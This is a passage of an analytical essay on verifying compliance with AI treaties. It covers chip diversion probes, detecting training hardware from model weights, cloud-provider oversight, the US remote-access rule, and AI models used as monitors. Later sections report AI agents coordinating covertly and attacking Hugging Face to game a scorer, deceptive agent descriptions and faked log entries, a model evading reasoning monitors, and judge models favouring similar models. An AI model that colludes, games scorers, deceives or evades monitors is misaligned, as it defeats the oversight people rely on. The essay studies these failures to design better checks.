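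The main inquiries concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Tom's Hardware reports that the research group C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. That is the value of what it bought, and nobody has publicly established how much of it, if any, reached China. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* gives a timeline from American officials:

- The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024.
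- It asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company in May 2025.
- Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

Huang gave a different reason for the decision. He told the Senate that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and seemed unwilling to let it look in all the boxes, so Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Both accounts could be true, but they don't show whether Nvidia would have acted without the government's request.

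About a month before the hearing, Huang had said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. That could be true even if Megaspeed had other chips in unopened boxes, since those had not been deployed. Boxed chips are the easiest to move, so a count that left them out would be weak evidence against diversion. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares two written statements from the same week. In the first, Huang said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In the second, he said only that he had not believed it was doing so.

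Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. MPR News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that the company promised to cooperate with investigators and hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Megaspeed chose the firm and presumably pays it, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, though the firm may still do the census well. At the hearing, Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of diversion by Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Justice Department and Singapore were also investigating.

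An honest inspector who only counts machines can also be misled. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes charges that the Justice Department filed in March 2026 over an intermediary's purchase of about $2.5 billion in servers. Prosecutors allege, but have yet to prove, that conspirators diverted about $510 million worth of the servers to China within a few weeks and used replicas to fool inspectors. A replica could pass a visual check but could not produce a signed attestation report, so inspectors could require one from each chip they count.

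### Changes at Nvidia

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports of undisclosed relationships, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. He denies giving her sensitive information and says he does not believe she was a spy. China also denies the allegation. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, the attorney general said that day that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion. Anyone relying on Nvidia needs to know whether a customer under investigation gained influence over the company that was supposed to check it. The board's inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang was still open when he returned.

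By 17 November, Nvidia's board had set up a committee on export controls. The company's existing trade compliance team would report to the committee, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*. The committee consists of independent directors, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*, and Nvidia is also recruiting a chief compliance officer who will answer to another board committee. TechRadar says the officer will also report directly to Huang.

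These changes address unclear responsibility within Nvidia. Lawmakers said that Huang had described the company's general counsel as responsible for export compliance, but the general counsel told them he was not in charge of it. A committee should at least make clear who must act on a warning. But its members are still directors of a company that profits from sales, and outsiders cannot see which customers it refuses. The relying party would learn more if Nvidia had to give a regulator a list of blocked inspections and missing chips, with the date it learned of each.

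The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned. It said that input from senior levels of the American government had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk, according to Mint's *‘We will continue to grow’*. That government had its own interests. President Trump acknowledged that concern about a falling stock market had helped prompt his support for Huang. The government also takes 25% of the revenue from the less powerful Nvidia chips that it allows China to buy, as Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports. This does not prove that officials were lenient, and other parts of the government were investigating Nvidia and tightening the rules. But Southland cannot treat the maker's government as a neutral check on the maker, because a government that shares in the sales has some of the same reasons to overlook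 where the chips go.

### Evidence from the models themselves

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, found a way to look for restricted chips without asking Nvidia or its customers. In a report dated 12 November 2026, he examined the published weights of AI models, the numbers that determine how a model turns input into an answer.

Before training, a developer's software fills the model with random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed and setup always produce the same numbers. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects where each random number ends up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* lists 132 cores for Nvidia's Hopper generation, and 148 and 152 for the two types of the newer Blackwell generation.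 Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip configuration for ones that would reproduce those few.

DePue found matches with Blackwell chips in six models that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026. Blackwell chips need an American licence for export to China, and according to his report, nobody has reported such a licence for these companies. The newest models he examined from five other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, still matched Hopper chips, so the method does not match every new Chinese model to Blackwell.

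DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched all 24 disclosures. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing that, so his tests on real chips are important additional evidence. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights from one DeepSeek model, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not. So many exact matches would be hard to explain as coincidence. The only alternative the researchers identified was specially configured AMD chips, which are also restricted. They ruled these out for that model and considered them very unlikely for the other five.

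Outside confirmation is still limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not named them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. He published his code, which lets others check the work without trusting him. But by 14 November, the public files covered only five sets of weights, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

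The match identifies the hardware that created the initial numbers, but a developer could have created them on one chip and trained the model on another. DePue therefore treats the match as evidence of training on Blackwell chips, not as proof. His estimates of how many chips each developer used are weaker, and he says he is not confident in them. The method also works only on models with published weights.

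The method may work less well in future, now that developers know about it. A developer that wanted to hide its use of Blackwell could generate the initial numbers on an older chip, or use software that arranges them differently. The method is therefore most useful for models released before developers had a reason to disguise them.

Even conclusive evidence that a model was trained on a particular type of chip would not show that anyone had smuggled one. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the report's statement that the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls. A Chinese company could have rented them in Malaysia without importing any. An investigator would need the data centre operator's records to find out.

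## Judging cloud providers

Most of the records such an investigator would need already exist, because a company that rents out chips has to know whom to bill and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as they use airlines to check passengers' identities and banks to watch for money laundering.

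Heim and colleagues propose four jobs for cloud providers. A provider would secure AI models and data against theft, keep records of who used how much computing, verify that customers are who they claim to be and doing what they declared, and enforce the rules by refusing, slowing or cutting off service. For example, it might refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government. They want verification and enforcement kept separate because a regulator may want a customer cut off based on intelligence the provider never had, and a violation the provider finds may call for something milder than a shutdown.

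The proposal is attractive because training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, and few companies can supply them. A regulator would supervise far fewer providers than there are banks. But a provider of that size is hard to replace if it verifies poorly. Heim and colleagues also judge that current security is adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against hackers working for a state, who might alter a provider's records as well as steal its customers' models.

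### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they collect.

| Information | Does the provider already collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login locations | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between computers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, and the work probably runs slower |
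| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, and the work probably runs slower |
| The customer's code, data and model | No, by design | The provider does not see it |

Billing records alone show the most computation a customer could have done. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and must report any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. In 30 days the chips could do at most 5.2 × 10^25 operations, so the provider can tell that the developer stayed below the threshold without examining its work. In 90 days they could do 1.6 × 10^26 at full speed, which exceeds the threshold, but at a more realistic 40% of full speed they would stay below it. A customer that could have exceeded the threshold may therefore not have done so, and billing records alone can't settle the question.

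A cloud provider has to work out what kind of computing a customer is doing from chip use and network traffic. Large training runs keep many chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to or from the internet. A model answering the public's questions exchanges much more data with the outside. The software that recognises these patterns was trained mostly on jobs that researchers ran themselves, and even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were unreported training runs, software with a 5% error rate in either direction would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 innocent jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing, that software compare the declarations with the measurements, and that staff follow up doubtful cases.

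With this information, a provider could enforce a ban on renting to named companies, a licence requirement for anyone who rents more than a set number of chips, or a duty to report large training runs. It could not enforce a ban on training with dangerous biological data or a duty to run a particular safety test, because it does not read customers' code or data. It can close a customer's account, but it cannot identify one forbidden model among the many a customer may be running. Customers might one day prove such details through attestation, but that would again require trusting the chip maker.

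A customer can also spread its work over several providers so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which criminals break a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid automatic reports. They recommend standard reports so that someone can add up a customer's computing across providers. Whoever does this would hold a record of every large developer's computing, which competitors and foreign governments would like to see.

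### Providers that own part of their customers

Of the three arrangements, a provider that owns no shares in its customer is the most independent, though it may still depend on that customer's rent. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Companies built data centres there and rented computing time to Chinese firms that could not buy the chips. A data centre built for such tenants loses its business if it reports them, even if it owns no shares in them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an American export rule already singles out any company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing. A regulator could treat the same share as a rough sign that the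 provider is no longer independent.

Some of the largest providers have invested in the AI companies they host. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft put its stake at roughly 27%, though later funding rounds may have reduced that. An investor that reports a violation reduces the value of its own shares. Google also sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, which gives it a reason to learn its customer's secrets and perhaps to judge it harshly. These opposing interests shouldn't be expected to cancel out.

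Meta mainly uses its data centres for its own work, so it would be verifying its own compliance. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. Under the rules, Meta would have to keep records, and falsifying them could be an offence, but the regulator would still be relying on Meta's account of its own activity.

Some invented figures show how much ownership matters. Suppose an AI company has broken a limit, and a report would reduce its value by $50 billion. Its cloud provider earns $1 billion in profit from the contract. If the provider stays silent, there is a one-in-five chance that someone else exposes the violation, in which case the provider suffers the same loss, L, as if it had reported, and also pays a penalty. A provider that cares only about money will therefore report when the penalty is more than 4L.

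| Provider | Loss from reporting, L | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Owns no part of the AI company | $1 billion | More than $4 billion |
| Owns 20% of it | $11 billion | More than $44 billion |
| Is the same company | $50 billion | More than $200 billion |

Regulators are unlikely to impose the two larger penalties, so raising the chance of exposure is more practical. If that chance were four in five, any penalty above $2.75 billion would give the provider with a 20% stake enough reason to report. The calculation leaves out an investor's reasons to be strict, such as fear that a dangerous model will ruin the whole investment. Those reasons are stronger for reckless violations than for merely profitable ones.

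### TD Bank

Banks have done this kind of work for decades. They must by law identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and government examiners check how well they do it. In October 2024 TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty to conspiring to break these rules and to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and bank regulators.

According to the Justice Department, the bank's controls had serious failings from January 2014 to October 2023. Executives held the compliance budget down while profits and risks grew. From 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated system did not monitor 92% of transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, and one of them gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep the deposits going.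 Criminal investigations of the launderers helped to expose the failings, which the bank had not voluntarily disclosed.

The gift cards were a form of capture, but most of the failure came from the bank saving money by not looking for laundering. The bank lacked diligence even though it owned no part of the laundering networks and got only a tiny share of its income from them, which made it more independent of them than most cloud providers are of a large AI developer. Its penalty was large by banking standards, but smaller than the $4 billion penalty that the most independent provider in the example above would need to face.

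TD Bank had millions of customers, but only a handful of companies rent enough chips to train an advanced model, so a cloud provider could not plausibly say it had too many of them to watch. Heim and colleagues suggest checking these companies as closely as banks check their riskiest clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on who ultimately owns them.

### The American rule on remote access

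The United States has begun to enlist data centres abroad in a similar way. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported in November 2026 that officials were completing a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 15 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 19 November. As an interim final rule, it applies during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

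The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some overseas data centres. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

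The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For 8-bit numbers, the threshold is therefore 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. Running at 40% of full speed, a cluster at the threshold would take over five years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about 19 days to reach the 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. The rule would probably hinder the largest training runs but still allow runs that MIRI would forbid.

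American companies that run data centres abroad have no general exemption from this control, according to WilmerHale. They need a licence even if they had the chips before they started serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Any data centre that was doing so before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the reports must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, and the type and number of chips.

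The rule also makes it harder for a supplier to benefit from not knowing who a data centre's customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether those customers are covered by the restrictions. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. If it does answer, the supplier's main evidence is the data centre's record of its own customer checks. The US government therefore relies on the supplier, who relies on the data centre, which relies partly on what its customers say about their owners, and all three have a financial interest in a reassuring answer.

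Two provisions also depend on facts that a provider cannot easily observe. The rule covers indirect access, as when a permitted customer trains a model for a Chinese company. The provider sees the customer's name and chip-hours, but not who will receive the model. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems" that never generate new content. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to rank products and posts. Patterns of power use and traffic might make a false claim to this exemption look suspicious, but confirming what a system is for would probably require looking at the system itself.

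The government's authority to enforce the rule is also open to dispute. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that export controls didn't cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bureau now says some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. If a court rejected that interpretation, a relying party could lose part of the enforcement it counted on, even if the providers kept good records.

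The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it, so its enforcement is worth watching. China's foreign ministry has objected and promised "necessary measures". The US may therefore press a Malaysian data centre to refuse a customer while China presses it to keep that customer.

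### Provider records or an outside check

A regulator can reasonably start with provider records when the rule concerns identity or quantity, the provider has no stake in the customer, and no single customer supplies much of the provider's income. This costs little because the records already exist, and no outsider needs to see anyone's code. The regulator should still examine the records from time to time, as TD Bank's case suggests. When the provider owns part of the customer or depends on it for most of its revenue, the regulator should always require an outside check.

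The check need not be very intrusive. An auditor can compare the provider's list of chips with the makers' sales records, and the hours it billed with its electricity use. The hours should add up to nearly the total available, as with the certificates that chips could issue for each job. Three million missing chip-hours could have supplied about 10^25 operations, at 10^15 a second for each chip. That is a tenth of the executive order's threshold but ten times MIRI's, so whether the gap is tolerable depends on which rule the auditor is checking.

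Because there are so few large customers, the auditor can review all of them each year instead of a sample. The regulator could also test the provider by trying to rent a large cluster through a shell company whose owner is hard to identify. Such tests would show whether staff ask questions, which tidy records do not establish.

The auditor would see names, quantities and power readings, which are commercially sensitive but reveal much less than a model or its training data. The check therefore requires only a little more trust compared with what it guards against. A company that runs its own data centres has no separate provider whose records could contradict its own, so the regulator should let it compute above the limit only if it accepts an outside check.

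## Judging AI systems used as monitors

A cloud provider cannot enforce a ban on training with dangerous biological data, because it does not read its customers' code and data. A human inspector could read them but would remember what they contained. An operator could instead have an AI model read them and report whether the customer broke the rule, then erase the model's record of them.

Such a monitor allows safeguards that UNSCOM could not have offered Iraq. Northland and Southland could each hold an identical copy and test it for months before agreeing to use it. They could then keep it unchanged, whereas a human inspector who starts out honest may later fall into debt and be tempted by bribes. They could also deny the monitor any memory of earlier jobs and block every output except "yes" and "no".

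Even one-word answers can reveal secrets if one side chooses the questions. Suppose Northland measures 1,000 kilometres by 1,000 and has hidden a missile somewhere. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to locate it to within a square kilometre, because each answer halves the area left to search. The two states therefore have to agree on the questions and how often the monitor answers them, as well as the form of the answers.

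### A model as the neutral party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using an AI model as an intermediary between parties who do not trust each other. They begin with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing what they own. Cryptographers solved it decades ago, but their methods become impractical when the private material is as untidy as documents or computer code. The proposed alternative works like this:

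1. The parties agree on a model and on the exact question it will answer.
2. They agree on what each may submit, such as a whole number, and on the only permitted answers, such as "first" and "second".
3. They confirm that a sealed computing environment is running the agreed model with the agreed question and limits.
4. Each party submits its private data to that environment.
5. The model answers, a filter blocks anything except a permitted answer, and the system erases what it has seen.

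One of the examples resembles a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' private data unsafely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. They agree on a model and a question, and the model reads the business's code and database and outputs only "yes" or "no". Southland could use the same method to check whether Northland's records show a training run above the cap.

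Shumailov and colleagues assume that the environment is secure and isolated, that nobody can tamper with the controls on what enters and leaves, and that someone has vetted the model for known flaws and back doors. They also assume that the model can do the job and behaves as the parties expect. They acknowledge that their proposal replaces one trusted third party with another, but argue that the trust is of a different kind because the model retains no memory of the parties' secrets and has no means of passing them on, so confidentiality doesn't depend on a person choosing to keep quiet.

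That protects secrets, which is a real gain, but it doesn't make the answer correct. A filter that allows only "yes" and "no" will still pass a wrong "no". In the earlier formula, the design reduces m, the harm from misuse, but does little about q, the chance of detection, or c, the chance of capture.

Shumailov and colleagues generated 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash whether a given colouring of each was valid, meaning that it used three colours and no two connected points shared one. The model was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. A monitor with that error rate would wrongly accuse a compliant state about six times out of seven. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even in 2024, so the score is weak evidence of what current models can do. A more lasting finding is that models did better when they wrote a program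 to check the colouring. Both states can read such a program and use it without the model.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) describe what they call the first working system of this kind. It allows answers in ordinary sentences, which are more useful than one word but can reveal more. Even when sealed inside secure hardware, the model could repeat secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He trained it to resist doing so and added a second component that rewords any answer containing sensitive information. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. All parties must still trust the hardware's manufacturer, so the doubts about chip makers also apply to the monitor.

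A monitor that answers only "yes" or "no" avoids most of that leakage but gives no reasons for its answer. If it reported a violation, Southland could not tell a secret training run from a clerical error, Northland would deny both, and other states would have no evidence to judge by. The treaty should therefore specify what happens after a "yes", such as a visit by inspectors from both states to the records in question.

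### Machines that enforce treaties

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers treaties that machines would enforce as well as monitor. States could jointly build an AI system whose only goal was to uphold their agreement. This would solve Fearon's commitment problem, because a rising state could bind itself to keep the agreement after it grew stronger. It would also answer Locke's objection to the sovereign, because a machine with no interests of its own would have no reason to abuse its subjects.

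The idea assumes that the states have solved what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to ensure that a highly capable machine pursues the goals its makers intended. If they got the goal slightly wrong, or one of them had secretly built in a loyalty to itself, they would find out only after arming the machine. They would also have to decide who could correct it. Anyone who could change its goal would control the machine, but if nobody could, every mistake in the treaty would be permanent.

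If an AI monitor wrongly reports a violation, the result is an unnecessary inspection, but if it can also impose penalties, the same mistake punishes an innocent state. Until someone can verify an AI system's goals, states have good reason to let AI systems report violations and leave the penalties to people.

### What neither side can read in the model

Northland and Southland can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same model. But a model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers how the model will behave in every situation.

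| What Southland wants to know | How it can check | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed model is running | Compare its hash with the one in the chip's report | The chip maker |
| Only "yes" or "no" gets out | Inspect the filter, which can be a very simple program | That the data has no other way out |
| The model keeps nothing | Cut the power after each job | That no other device stored a copy |
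| The model judges correctly | Try it on cases with known answers | Its answers in unfamiliar cases |
| The model has no aim that would bias its answers | Look for bias in the tests | Most of it |

The last row matters most when Southland is worried about the aims of an AI system in Northland. If Southland cannot verify that system's aims, it probably cannot verify the monitor's either, and it then has two systems to worry about. Good behaviour in tests does not prove that a system's aims are good, for the reason Hobbes gave about people who behave well out of fear. Vetting for known back doors is not enough either, since Crypto AG's machines also passed the ordinary tests.

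Letting both states examine the model also has a drawback. Shumailov and colleagues note that anyone with a copy of an open model can search in private for inputs that it misjudges. Northland can therefore look for the monitor's weaknesses using the same access that lets Southland check it for bias.

### Shared errors

A monitor may also fail because it resembles the system it checks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes and whether a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models like itself.

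Counting agreements is not enough, because two good models will agree often by chance. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure of similarity subtracts this chance agreement:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means their errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

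They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arises because better models resemble good judges and also deserve better marks. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from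 one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

Another result from Goel and colleagues suggests that choosing a monitor from a different company would not be enough to solve this. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the models' basic design might not help much either.

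The study shows a correlation, so something other than similarity may explain the judges' generous scores. The models are from early 2025 or before, and marking exam answers is very different from detecting a treaty violation. The results are most relevant where a monitor looks for unintentional errors. If an AI system that screens laboratory orders wrongly treats a dangerous chemical as harmless, a monitor with similar training may make the same mistake and approve the order. Southland can test for this by giving both systems the same difficult cases and counting how many both get wrong.

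### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software by launching tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. It intended most of them to have no contact with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from that AI evaluation group and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

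The agents shared several resources, which undermined their isolation. They all used one internal service for installing software, and the message board was inside it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had built an earlier board there in May with a login that the company had given them all. OpenAI withdrew the shared login and rebuilt the service in early July, but agents set up a new board there almost as soon as testing resumed.

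They also had similar training. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which it had let agents work together (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). METR noticed that agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, and suggests that copies of the same or similar models, doing similar tasks, may need little explanation from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model.

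Finally, many of the agents could not do their own tasks honestly, so they all gained from finding a way to fool the automatic scorer. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and many took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

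OpenAI detected warning signs at least twice before the attack, and nobody acted on them in time. One team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant that activity was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and according to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

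The incident does not show that a monitor would side with the system it was checking. These agents were not monitors, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and many agents ran for days with tools that a monitor answering one question would not need. They also got in each other's way. The incident is better evidence against counting copies of the same AI as independent checks. If Southland runs 1,000 copies of one monitor and they all answer "no", it learns little more than it would from one. If Southland wants separate monitors to check each other, it should list every service, login and training method they share, and have someone test whether they can communicate instead of taking the operator's word that they can't.

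### Investigating with a model that took part

In its own investigation, METR faced the problem of whether a monitor's aims can be trusted. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that same model.

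The copies produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. The copy that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

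METR found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but said it could not rule out having missed one. It also found small faked entries in about 7% of the agents' records. Its automatic searches missed some of these, probably because they were hard to follow, so the quality of the records limits how reliable a monitor that reads them can be.

The report deserves some credit for setting out these weaknesses, especially since OpenAI defined the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information. METR also says the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Using another company's model would have reduced the worry about divided loyalties, although the two models might still have made the same errors. But OpenAI would have had to show its confidential records to a competitor's system, which is the problem a sealed intermediary is supposed to solve.

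### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to search this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. The search may reveal a plan before the model acts on it. But because the monitored model writes the evidence, a change in what it writes can make the monitor less effective, even if the monitor itself stays the same.

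OpenAI reported such a decline when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, compared with earlier models. OpenAI also said in a safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions.

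OpenAI noted that the finding comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It had seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning in text that appeared to be about something else, so it thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. A model can leave a simple plan unwritten but may need to write down a complicated one. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

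A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so the admission is more convincing than the reassurance. Southland cannot learn from either how often Astra would evade a monitor without being told to.

Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same internal layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

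A treaty that relied on reasoning monitors would need something like that standard. Otherwise Northland could weaken the monitor by adopting a new design for ordinary commercial reasons, without breaking any rule. Southland would also have to repeat its tests on each new model, because a detection rate measured on the old model might not apply to the new one.

### Weaker, narrower and tested

People who favour AI monitors can reply that a monitor need not be as capable as the system it watches. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with the coloured networks, which a few lines of code can check. A weaker model is also less able to pursue a hidden aim. If the monitor only has to compare a training record with a written limit, its makers can leave out tools, internet access and anything else it does not need.

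Some indirect evidence suggests that a weaker model can contribute something a stronger one lacks. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 kinds of task. The larger models improved more when their errors differed more from those of the smaller models. They also learned to answer some questions that the smaller models got right but that large models trained on the correct answers still got wrong. The experiment tested teaching, not monitoring, but it suggests that Southland should consider how much a monitor differs from the model it checks, as well as how capable it is.

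An AI monitor's clearest advantage over a human inspector is that it can be tested hundreds of times without remembering earlier tests. Northland and Southland can test a frozen model this way and then use the copy they tested. Suppose each state secretly prepares 150 records containing violations, and the monitor catches all 300. As with the sampled chips, a monitor that missed 1% or more of such violations would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. The states should also test it on records without violations. If the monitor reads 10,000 such records a year and wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors will make 100 unnecessary visits.

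The same method can reveal favouritism. The states can submit each record twice, once under Northland's name and once under Southland's, and see whether the answer changes. That would catch a crude bias, but not one that appears only in circumstances neither state thought to test.

These tests show only how well a monitor catches violations like the ones in the sample, and a weak monitor may fail to understand a new kind. The reply is therefore strongest for narrow factual questions, such as whether a record shows more computing than the treaty allows, though an ordinary program may answer those just as well. It is weakest for questions such as whether an advanced AI system is deceiving its developer, because nobody has a reliable set of known cases to test a monitor on, and a monitor able to answer might have to be about as capable as the system under suspicion. Southland can reasonably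 use an AI monitor there to suggest where people should look, but it should not clear a system just because the monitor reports no deception.

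## Dividing trust so that no single party has to be believed

Southland can divide the checking so that it never has to rely solely on an inspector, a chip maker or an AI monitor. The United States and the Soviet Union did this during the Cold War. They had no neutral party they both trusted, so each sent its own people to check the other.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

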